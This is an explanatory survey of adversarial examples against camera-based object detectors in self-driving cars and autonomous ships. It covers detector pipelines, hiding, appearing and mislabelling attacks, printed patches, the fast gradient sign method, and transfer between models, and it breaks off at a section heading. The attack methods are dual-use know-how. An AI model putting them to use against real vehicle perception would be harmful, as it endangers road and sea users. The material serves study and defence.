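# Adversarial examples against camera-based object detection in self-driving vehicles and autonomous ships, from 2013 to 2026

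## How a camera-based detector works and what it means to fool one

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained model gives a wrong output. Researchers first described such inputs for deep image classifiers in 2013 and 2014, using changes to photographs that were too faint for a person to notice. Self-driving cars use camera images to find other road users, signs and traffic lights, and autonomous ships use them to find other vessels, buoys and swimmers. Both rely on an object detector, a neural network that takes in an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class ("car", "stop sign", "sailing boat") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Someone who can change that list with a printed pattern on a sign or a hull may be able to change what the vehicle does next. The size of the effect depends on how the image is processed between the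 camera and the vehicle's controls.

### From pixels to boxes

A classifier gives one answer for a whole picture. A detector has to settle how many objects there are, where each one is and what it is, and it does so by making far too many guesses and then throwing most of them away. In the notation of Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, each guess, or candidate, is a bundle of numbers:

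$$\hat{o}_i = (\hat{b}^x_i, \hat{b}^y_i, \hat{b}^w_i, \hat{b}^h_i, \hat{C}_i, \hat{p}_i)$$

The four $b$ values give the centre, width and height of a box. $\hat{C}_i$ is the objectness score, the estimated probability that the box holds a real object of any kind, and $\hat{p}_i$ is a list of probabilities, one per class. Training reduces the sum of three losses (measures of error) for objectness, the box and the class. An attacker can target any of these losses.

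Most detectors then apply two filters. The confidence threshold removes every candidate with a low score. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates, because a network usually puts several boxes on the same object. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the next-highest box that remains. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences for driving detectors, sets the confidence threshold at 0.3 and the IoU limit at 0.4, in line with common practice.

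Suppose a stop sign fills a square of 100 by 100 pixels. This example uses those two settings, and the other numbers are invented. The network places candidate A exactly on the sign, with an objectness of 0.90 and a stop-sign probability of 0.92, which multiply to a score of 0.83. Candidate B is the same size but lies 20 pixels to the right and scores 0.64. Candidate C lies on a red awning and scores 0.12. The threshold removes C. A and B share 8,000 pixels and together cover 12,000, an IoU of 0.67, so non-maximum suppression deletes B. The detector correctly outputs one stop sign, with a score of 0.83.

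Now someone puts a sticker on the sign. A's stop-sign probability barely changes, from 0.92 to 0.90, but its objectness falls to 0.30, which lowers its score to 0.27. B's score falls to 0.20. Both scores are below the 0.3 threshold, so the detector outputs an empty list. That output doesn't show that A was within 0.03 of the threshold, or that the network still gave it a 90% probability of being a stop sign if it was an object at all.

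If the sticker had suppressed only candidate A, candidate B would have taken its place and the car would still have detected the stop sign. To hide an object, an attacker has to suppress every candidate that covers it, which is why NIST (2025), the US standards institute, considers detectors harder to attack than classifiers. A threshold of 0.25 would also have kept the sign detected, but lowering the threshold admits more false detections like the awning. Wu and colleagues show a street scene in which the lower of two thresholds recovers an attacked stop sign but also admits a false detection, while the higher one removes both.

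### One stage, two stages, or a fixed set of slots

Detectors differ in how they produce the candidates. One-stage detectors do it in a single pass. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the original YOLO, which divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, or 98 in all. It scores each box by multiplying the class probability, the probability of an object, and the expected IoU with the true box, so the score falls to zero if any of the three does.

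Two-stage detectors first find regions that might contain an object and then classify them. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) uses a small network to score about 20,000 reference boxes in a 1000 by 600 pixel image by how likely each is to contain an object. Non-maximum suppression cuts these to about 2,000, and up to 300 go to the second stage, which names the object and adjusts the box. The large version of Faster R-CNN ran at 5 frames per second, against 45 for the base version of YOLO, though on different graphics cards. This difference in speed largely explains why so much of the work on vehicles uses YOLO.

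Transformer detectors do without the clean-up step, non-maximum suppression. DETR, introduced by Carion, Massa and colleagues in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020), has a fixed number of output slots, each of which returns either one object or the label "no object". Training matches every true object to exactly one slot, so duplicates count as errors and the network learns to avoid them. DETR did better than Faster R-CNN on large objects but worse on small ones, which is a drawback for detecting distant buoys. More recent YOLO models, YOLOv10 (2024) and YOLO26, also run without non-maximum suppression, according to *YOLO26* (2026). An attacker cannot target that step in these detectors, but can still attack the main target, the score that decides whether an object appears in the output.

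### Between the detector and the brakes

In the usual modular design, the detector passes its list of boxes to a tracker, which links them from frame to frame into objects with a history and a speed. A planner uses the tracked objects to choose a manoeuvre. A controller turns the manoeuvre into steering and braking commands or, on a ship, into rudder and engine commands. The tracker can bridge a gap of a few frames, so missing an object in one frame does not necessarily make the vehicle fail to stop.

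Attackers may want any of four failures from the detector. A hiding attack makes it miss a real object, as in the example of the sticker. An appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. A mislabelling attack leaves the box where it is and changes the class. The detector can also misplace an object, with the right class on a box of the wrong position or size. *TOG* (2020) illustrates hiding, appearing and mislabelling on a single photograph of a person riding a bicycle. Under the hiding attack the detector returns nothing. Under the appearing attack it returns a large number of imprecise boxes, all with high confidence. Under the mislabelling attack it returns the correct boxes with the wrong names on them. The method behind hiding and appearing is nearly the same: Chow and colleagues follow the gradient of the objectness loss in one direction to empty the list and in the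 other to flood it. (A gradient gives, for every pixel, the direction and rate at which a small change in that pixel changes the loss.)

*NumbOD* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest case of misplaced objects. Its attack moves the predicted boxes towards the top left corner of the image, shrinks them, and lowers the score of the true class. A misplaced or shrunken box can also cause a serious error in estimated distance, because a camera does not measure distance directly. A system that estimates distance from apparent size would place a car at twice its true distance if the car's box shrank to half its correct height.

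### What attackers know and what they can touch

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's parameters and can compute its gradients. NIST's broader definition also includes knowledge of the training data and any defences, so that a system can be tested against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker has none of this knowledge and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) divides black-box attacks by whether the attacker sees confidence scores or only the final decision, and adds a variant in which the attacker builds the example on a different model and hopes it also fools the target. This variant is often the realistic one for a detector sealed inside a production car, because an outsider can see how the car behaves but not the detector's scores or boxes. NIST classes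 cases between white-box and black-box, such as a known architecture with unknown parameters, as grey-box.

The size of the change needs a measure as well. Write $\delta$ for the perturbation, the difference between the altered and the original image, with one entry per colour value. Two norms dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

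The maximum norm is the largest change to any single value, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Attackers usually fix a budget $\epsilon$ and look for the most damaging $\delta$ whose norm stays within it. The choice of norm matters because changes with the same Euclidean norm can look very different. Colour values run from 0 to 255. A change of 8 to every value in a 640 by 640 image is barely visible, while a change of 128 to every value in one 40 by 40 square leaves an obvious blotch. Both changes have a Euclidean norm of about 8,870, but the maximum norm is 16 times larger for the blotch.

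The blotch is in effect a patch: a visible pattern confined to one region, with no limit on how strongly it changes the pixels there. Wu and colleagues write the patched image as

$$X_{adv} = M \odot A(P) + (1 - M) \odot X$$

where $P$ is the pattern, $A$ scales and turns it to fit the scene, and the mask $M$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. Someone with a patch gives up invisibility and gets something that a printer can produce.

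Attacks on a detector can be digital or physical. A digital attack edits the image after the camera has taken it, so the attacker must already have access to the vehicle's data. A physical attack changes the scene with a sticker, poster or projector, and the pattern has to work despite distance, viewing angle, lighting and the camera's own distortions. Wu and colleagues allow only physical attacks in their threat model, which seems the right assumption for vehicles on a public road. Many of the most dramatic results, however, come from digital attacks. Chow and colleagues reduced a YOLOv3 detector from good accuracy to almost none in about a second per image, without changing any colour value by more than about 8 out of 255. But they altered some 98% of the pixels, which nobody at the roadside can do, so their result is strong evidence that the model is vulnerable but weak evidence that it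 could be fooled this way on the road.

All of these attacks take place at test time, after the model has been trained. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data, so the finished model is already faulty. The two can look alike from outside. In a kind of poisoning called a backdoor, a particular sticker triggers the error because the attacker trained the model to associate them, whereas an adversarial patch works on a model whose training nobody tampered with. Fog, glare, rain and salt on the lens also lower confidence scores, sometimes below the threshold, but these are natural corruptions. Nobody chose them to suit the model, and engineers can estimate how often they occur, which they cannot do for an attacker's actions.

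### How researchers count success

Precision and recall describe a detector's output on ordinary images. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off for one class. It is the mean of the precision values at evenly spaced recall levels, with all detections ranked by confidence. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. A box counts as right only if its IoU with the true box reaches a set value, which is 0.5 for mAP50 and 0.75 for mAP75.

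Attacks can sharply lower these figures. In the YOLOv3 experiment, mAP fell from 83.43% to 0.56% on the test images of PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. Zhou and colleagues attacked nine detectors, including one-stage, two-stage and transformer models, on the COCO collection. Their attack lowered mAP50 from between 47.58% and 60.79% to between 0.27% and 5.49%. Both experiments used white-box attacks on digital images. Missed objects reduce recall and invented ones reduce precision. Either can lower mAP, so a low score alone does not show whether a car is at risk of failing to brake or of braking for nothing.

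Attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack reaches its goal, is closer to what an attacker cares about. But researchers define "trial" and "goal" for themselves, so an 80% success rate can mean very different things in two papers. For hiding attacks, Chow and colleagues count objects, and they treat an object as hidden only if no box covers it any longer. For appearing attacks, they count images, and a single extra box is enough for success. Wu and colleagues count frames, and they accept a missed, misclassified or badly placed object as a success. A stop sign that the detector labels as an umbrella would therefore count as a success for Wu and colleagues but as a failure under Chow and colleagues' hiding measure.

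It is even harder to predict the outcome of a drive from results on single frames. A car at 50 km/h that first has a stop sign in range at 50 metres reaches it in 3.6 seconds, or about 108 frames at 30 frames per second. If an attack hid the sign in 90% of frames, and each frame were independent, the detector would still find the sign in about 11 of them, and the chance of missing it in every frame would be roughly 1 in 90,000. But neighbouring frames are almost identical, so missed detections tend to occur in consecutive frames. The 11 frames in which the sign is detected might all fall at the far end of the approach, before the planner has to act, or just where braking must begin. The same 90% rate could therefore result in a car that runs the sign every time or one that always stops, and only a test that counts whole approaches or drives can show which occurs.

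### What single-sensor means

Single-sensor detection relies on one kind of sensor, here the camera, even if the vehicle has several cameras. Eight cameras give a car better coverage than one, and two overlapping views can yield a depth estimate, but all eight record reflected light, which a printed pattern changes.

A camera measures the brightness of light in each pixel, normally in three colour bands. This makes it the best of the common sensors for reading a sign or telling a tug from a yacht, but it also means that printed patterns can fool it. Radar sends out radio waves and times the echo. It measures range, bearing and, in many designs, the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. It works at night and in most fog, but its picture is too coarse to read a sign. Lidar times the echoes of laser pulses and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points. It shows shape in much finer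 detail than radar but has a shorter range in fog or heavy rain. Sensor fusion combines data from different kinds of sensor into one account of the surroundings. An attacker who wants to hide a van from a fused system may have to disguise its echo as well as its appearance, depending on how the system handles conflicting sensor data.

Ships can also use AIS, a radio system through which vessels report their identity, position, course and speed. AIS relays only what other vessels' equipment reports, so the receiving ship must rely on its own sensors to detect a kayak, a drifting container or a vessel whose crew has switched off the transmitter. A false report also looks the same as a true one. But a pattern on a hull cannot alter an AIS message, so when a large vessel reports its position honestly, the receiving ship can locate it without using cameras.

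## 2013 and 2014: the first adversarial examples and the linear explanation

Email spammers were among the first people to fool trained classifiers on purpose, long before anyone tried it on deep networks. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer looks for the "minimum cost camouflage" that will get a message past the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, found that a spammer could get half of the blocked messages through by adding 150 innocent words or fewer, and that 30 words were enough for someone who could send test messages to the filter. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, used gradients instead of word lists. They altered a handwritten 3 step by step until a linear classifier classified it as a 7, and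 they got malicious PDF files past a linear malware detector almost every time by adding as few as 5 to 10 keywords. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, count the early spam work as the first adversarial examples and object to accounts that begin in 2014. The new finding in the papers on deep image classifiers was that the change could be too small for a person to see.

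### The smallest change that flips a label

A network that classifies a photograph correctly ought to classify slightly altered copies correctly too, because a tiny change to the pixels does not turn a lorry into a bird. Researchers generally took this smoothness for granted. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested it by searching for counterexamples. They took an image $x$ with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$ of their choice, and looked for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that would produce that label:

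$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=l, \quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

The last condition keeps the result a valid image. This is close to the spammer's camouflage problem, with Euclidean distance as the cost. It is hard to solve directly, because the label jumps from one value to another and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

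$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,|\delta| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+\delta,\,l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n$$

The loss is low when the network gives label $l$ a high probability, and $c$ sets how much weight the search puts on keeping the change small. They solved this problem with a version of L-BFGS that keeps every variable within fixed limits. L-BFGS is a standard optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves. They repeated the calculation for different values of $c$, a procedure called a line search, to find the smallest change that still produced $l$. Because $c$ multiplies the size of the change, this should mean finding the largest $c$ that works, although the paper has "minimum", apparently by mistake. The procedure would find the smallest possible change if the loss were convex, with a single lowest point like a bowl, but for a neural network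 it finds only an approximation, so a smaller change may exist.

The search by Szegedy and colleagues succeeded on every image they tried. In the best-known results, they altered randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, had classified correctly, and AlexNet then labelled every one an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065. If this is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, as in the paper's digit experiments, it amounts to less than 2 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image. The paper magnifies the differences ten times to make them visible. The researchers also attacked a classifier that decided only whether a picture contained a car. It was built on a network with about a billion parameters, and it failed to recognise the cars in the altered pictures.

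Random noise of the same size as an adversarial perturbation has almost no effect. On MNIST, a collection of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.058 raised one small network's error rate on its training images from 0% to 100%. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused that network no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused 5%. With noise of size 1, which left the digits barely readable to a person, the network still classified 51% of them correctly. This helps to explain why nobody had noticed the problem in ordinary testing. Random noise changes an image in a random direction, and such a direction is almost never harmful. An engineer who tests a camera system with grain, fog and glare could miss the problem for the same reason.

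Szegedy and colleagues also looked for the source of the instability inside AlexNet. For each layer $\phi_k$ they computed an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant $L_k$, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs:

$$\|\phi_k(x)-\phi_k(x+\delta)\| \le L_k\,\|\delta\|$$

Most layers multiply their input by a matrix of weights and then set negative values to zero. The second step never pushes two points further apart, so the bound on how much a layer can enlarge a change to its input is the most that the matrix can stretch any input (its largest singular value). For AlexNet's eight layers, the bounds were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5, 11, 3.12, 4 and 4. Multiplied together, they give a bound of about 790,000 for the whole network, leaving aside its normalisation steps. Under this bound, an input change of length 0.001 could move the output by as much as 790.

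That figure is an upper limit, and the network may never come near it. To reach it, a change would have to leave the first layer in exactly the direction that the second layer stretches most, and so on through all eight layers. Large bounds therefore do not prove that adversarial examples exist, though small ones would prove that none exist within a certain distance, because the scores could not move far enough for one class to overtake another. AlexNet's bounds are much too large to give a useful guarantee of this kind. Szegedy and colleagues suggested penalizing each bound during training but did not test the idea.

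### The linear explanation

The 2013 paper contains a clue that its main discussion leaves aside: the attack also worked on plain linear classifiers, which have no hidden layers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this the starting point of their explanation. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, which gives the dot product $w^\top x$. A perturbation adds a second dot product:

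$$w^\top(x+\delta) = w^\top x + w^\top\delta$$

If no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, the attacker can raise the score most by adding $\epsilon$ to every value with a positive weight and subtracting $\epsilon$ from every value with a negative weight, so that $\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. If the weights have an average magnitude of $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values. The effect on the score therefore grows with $n$, even though no pixel value changes by more than $\epsilon$.

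The effect becomes large at the image sizes that detectors use. A 640 by 640 colour image has 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 inputs. Suppose that every weight has the same magnitude $m$ and that every input moves by one brightness step, or 1/255. If each change has the same sign as its weight, the score moves by 1,228,800 × $m$/255, which is about 4,800$m$. If the signs are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by √1,228,800 × $m$/255, which is about 4$m$. The two perturbations are equally large and equally hard to see, but the first moves the score about 1,100 times as far.

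Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are nearly linear over short distances. Designers prefer components such as the rectified linear unit, which passes positive values on unchanged and outputs zero for the rest, because networks built from them are easy to train. Close to an image $x$ with true label $y$, a straight-line approximation to the loss $J$ is

$$J(x+\delta,\,y) \approx J(x,\,y) + \delta^\top\nabla_x J(x,\,y)$$

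The gradient $\nabla_x J$ now stands where $w$ stood before, and the same reasoning gives the most damaging perturbation:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,\,y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method. It needs a single gradient calculation, whereas L-BFGS needs many for each value of $c$. It also solves an easier problem, because it pushes the image away from the correct label rather than toward a particular wrong one, and it uses the whole budget $\epsilon$ even when a smaller change would be enough.

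Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The softmax classifier in the table is a single linear layer that turns scores into probabilities. A maxout network is a deep network whose units each output the largest of several linear functions.

| Classifier | Images | Step $\epsilon$ | Error on attacked images | Average confidence |
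|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

The changes to the digits were visible. A step of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, and about four times the average distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed on the same collection. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this size by noting that nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the altered digits easily. They also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large network for photographs, gave to an image, using a step of only 0.007, which matches the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. They showed this for only one image and gave no error rate.

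Both papers studied classifiers. The fast gradient sign method is easy to adapt to detectors because it needs only a loss with a gradient with respect to the pixels, and the objectness attack by Chow and colleagues builds on the same principle. The error rates measured on classifiers do not carry over to detectors as easily, because an attack that hides an object has to suppress every candidate box on it.

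Another experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues is closer to an appearing attack. They gave digit classifiers 10,000 images of random noise and counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 50%. The maxout network did so on 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Its softmax output forces the ten probabilities to add up to 1, so it has no output for "none of these". With a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, the error rate fell to 68%. Detectors can output "no object", and they learn to do so from the background in their training images, so these rates probably overstate how readily a detector reports an object in random noise.

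### Rare pockets or broad regions

The two papers disagree about where adversarial examples lie. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that they form "pockets" so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, even though one lies close to virtually every image. They compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers (the fractions), which lie arbitrarily close to every real number. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate the comparison with an invented classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every fraction wrong. A real number picked at random is almost certain not to be a fraction, so the classifier would get a perfect score on a random test. But an attacker could fool it on any number by changing it to a nearby fraction. The mathematics is sound but, as Tanay and Griffin point out,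 it does not explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

Goodfellow and colleagues took an image of a handwritten 4, perturbed it by increasing amounts in the direction given by the fast gradient sign method, and recorded the scores for all ten digits. The scores changed almost linearly with the size of the perturbation, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of sizes. If adversarial examples lay only in narrow pockets, the errors would have come in short bursts with correct answers in between. They concluded that adversarial examples fill broad regions and that the direction of the perturbation matters more than the exact end point. Almost any perturbation that points partly along the gradient will cause an error if it is large enough.

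Some of the figures in the 2013 paper fit the idea of broad regions better than the paper's own idea of narrow pockets, at least for small networks and digits. Szegedy and colleagues enlarged their perturbations for three digit-recognition networks from about 0.06 to 0.1, and each network still misclassified every image made for it. If the images had been in narrow pockets, the larger perturbations should have carried them out the other side. Broad regions are also more worrying for anything that relies on a camera, because printing and photographing a pattern shifts every pixel value a little. That would move an image out of a narrow pocket but could easily leave it inside a broad region. Broad regions also make it less surprising that, as both papers report, an example made for one network often fools another.

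### Adversarial training and the twelve-network ensemble

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data of a small digit network. Its error on ordinary test digits fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size trained with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) alone. They gave no figure for its resistance to new attacks, and L-BFGS was too slow for larger experiments. The fast gradient sign method made it practical to produce fresh examples throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss after an attack:

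$$\tilde{J} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,J(x,\,y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,J\big(x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,\,y)),\,y\big)$$

The gradient comes from the network in its current state, so the attack changes as the network learns. Training on these attacks cut the maxout network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on ordinary digits also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84% in a first run, and a larger network averaged 0.78% over five runs.

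When the adversarially trained network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%, so a confidence threshold would have missed most of these errors. The 17.9% error rate also applies only to the single-step attack used in training. An attacker can instead take many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one, and later versions of adversarial training use such attacks. Still, the improvement came from the direction of the changes and not just from extra variety in the training images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained two comparison networks on digits with random noise of up to the same size, and these still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked digits. Random noise has an average dot product of zero with any set of weights, so it rarely makes an image harder for the network to classify.

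They also tested whether averaging the predictions of several networks would cancel out the errors peculiar to each one. They trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and combined them into an ensemble. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of images altered to fool all twelve networks, and 87.9% of images altered to fool just one of them. An attacker who could inspect only one network would thus have been almost as successful, which suggests that running several similar detectors on the same camera image would be a weak safeguard.

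Of the models Goodfellow and colleagues tried, radial basis function (RBF) networks, which respond strongly only to inputs near a stored centre, came closest to failing safely. A shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. However, RBF networks generalise poorly, and when the researchers built deeper models of a similar kind, those that resisted attack fitted their training data poorly. Low confidence in a classifier can trigger a warning, but a detector discards boxes that score below a threshold, so it would miss the object.

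### Criticism of the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin object to the step from many pixels to a large effect. A larger image increases the perturbation's contribution to the score, but it also increases the contribution of the image itself. A linear classifier with a constant offset $b$ can change its answer only if

$$\epsilon\,\|w\|_1 \ge |w^\top x+b|$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the magnitudes of the weights. A shift of 4,800$m$ is harmless if the score starts 100,000$m$ from the boundary. To test the point, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size to tell 3s from 7s. Both had an error rate of 2.7%. To make 99% of the digits fail, they needed a perturbation with a Euclidean norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread over all the pixels, both come to about 0.16 per pixel, so the attacker gained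 nothing from having more than 50 times as many pixels to change.

They also constructed a linear problem that has no adversarial examples. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier trained on 5,000 images of each class learns to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. An attacker can change its answer only by shifting the right half past mid-grey, where a person would also be unsure of the class. Changing every pixel by 1/255 covers less than 1% of that distance. Linearity and a large number of inputs are therefore not enough to produce adversarial examples.

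Tanay and Griffin attribute adversarial examples to the position of the boundary between classes. Real images fill only a small part of the space of all possible pixel values. A boundary can separate two classes well within that part but tilt so that it runs very close to the data just outside it. A small change that moves an image out of that part then crosses the boundary. The tilt need not reduce accuracy, because real images hardly vary in the direction of the tilt. In their experiments, stronger regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple) reduced the tilt and made attacks harder. Szegedy and colleagues reported a similar pattern in the 2013 paper. As they increased the weight decay on their linear digit classifiers, the average distortion needed to fool them rose from 0.062 to 0.14, but the test error also rose, from 7.4% to 20%.

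Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, defend the linear approach but correct its estimate of how the shift grows with $n$. Engineers usually start training with weights whose typical size is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so that units with many inputs don't produce larger outputs than units with few. If $m$ is $1/\sqrt{n}$, the shift $\epsilon m n$ becomes $\epsilon\sqrt{n}$. For a step of 1/255, this gives 0.11 for a 28 by 28 grey image and 4.3 for a 640 by 640 colour image. The shift is about 40 times as large for the larger image, whereas it would be nearly 1,600 times as large if it grew in proportion to $n$. This scaling also weakens Tanay and Griffin's first objection, because the ordinary score stays about the same size while the attacker's contribution grows.

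Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the $\sqrt{n}$ growth for most common types of network before training. In their experiments, it persisted after training and faded only with strong regularisation. Tanay and Griffin may have seen no such growth with enlarged digits because they regularised their classifiers heavily enough to lose some accuracy. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that the average size of a network's gradients closely tracked its vulnerability, which is good evidence that much of the damage happens over distances at which a straight-line approximation still holds.

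Some later evidence does not fit the linear explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), by Ilyas and colleagues, cites earlier work that found adversarial examples where the linear approximation breaks down. It also cites evidence that less linear classifiers are no more robust, although Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped they would be. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the problem to non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in ordinary images but that a small perturbation can reverse.

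The fast gradient sign method is still in use, and gradient-based attacks remain the standard way to probe a network, but few researchers would now call linearity the whole explanation for adversarial examples. They have not agreed on a replacement. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that the cause may be superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The features overlap slightly, so activating one also activates others a little. An attacker can nudge many overlapping features at once until the small effects add up to a large one, much as small pixel changes add up in the dot product in the 2014 linear explanation.

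Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that store up to 100 features in 20 units. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, and adversarial training reduced both. In ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, and only with an indirect measure. The result supported the idea. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links attacks to superposition. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (August 2026) connects it to the account by Ilyas and colleagues: adversarial training makes a network stop using its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. The paper still describes the origin of adversarial examples as an open area of research. Engineers cannot yet predict from theory how vulnerable a particular detector will be, so they have to attack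 it to find out.

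## 2013 to 2019: why an attack on one model fools another

L-BFGS and the fast gradient sign method both need the gradients of the network under attack. An attacker without access to the detector in a car or ship cannot compute them, but can train or download a similar model, called a surrogate, and make an adversarial example for that. If the example also fools the detector in the car or ship, it has transferred. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest to attack and defend image classifiers, gives transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the data and other factors. According to a review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), examples can also transfer between models that do different tasks, such as labelling every pixel and detecting objects. However, most of the early measurements come from classifiers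 rather than object detectors.

### Two halves of MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits of MNIST into two halves and trained three small networks. They trained networks A and B, which had layers of different sizes, on the first half, and network C, which had the same layer sizes as A, on the second. For each network, they altered the test digits just enough to make it misclassify every one, then tested the other two networks on the altered digits. They repeated the test with the changes enlarged to a distortion of 0.1, and again with random noise.

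| Test digits altered by | Distortion | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Attack on B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Attack on C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Attack on A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Attack on B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Attack on C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
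| Random noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At the original size, transfer was weak. Network C misclassified 5.9% of the digits altered to fool A, compared with 2.1% of unaltered digits. When the distortion was increased to 0.1, the same attack fooled C 43% of the time and B 98% of the time, while random noise of that size had almost no effect. Larger changes probably transfer better because a search for the smallest change stops just past the decision boundary of the network it is attacking. Another network's boundary may lie slightly further in the same direction, so a larger change crosses both. An attacker who cannot inspect the target network will therefore usually have to make a more visible change.

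Shared training data helped the attacker more than a shared design did. C had the same layer sizes as A, yet the enlarged examples made for A fooled C less than half as often as they fooled B. Transfer also depended on the direction. At the original size, examples made for A fooled B four times as often as examples made for B fooled A.

### The shared linear classifier

Different networks often give the same wrong answer to a transferred example. Goodfellow and colleagues thought their linear explanation could account for this. A linear classifier learns nearly the same weights from different samples of the same data. If deep networks all resemble that one linear classifier, a perturbation aligned with its weights should push them all towards the same wrong class.

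To test this, they made adversarial digits for a maxout network and gave them to two simpler models, a linear shallow softmax classifier and a nonlinear shallow RBF network. When the maxout network and the softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the maxout and RBF networks. Across all digits the maxout network got wrong, including those the simpler model got right, agreement was 54.6% for the softmax classifier and 16.0% for the RBF network.

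Two models choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would agree about 11% of the time, so 54.3% is high for a supposedly non-linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that RBF networks must be partly linear too. But some digits look alike, and any classifier that gets a 4 wrong is likely to call it a 9. If that resemblance explains the RBF network's agreement, linearity explains little beyond the gap between 54% and 85%. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linearity accounts for a significant proportion of shared mistakes.

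### Building a surrogate from the target's answers

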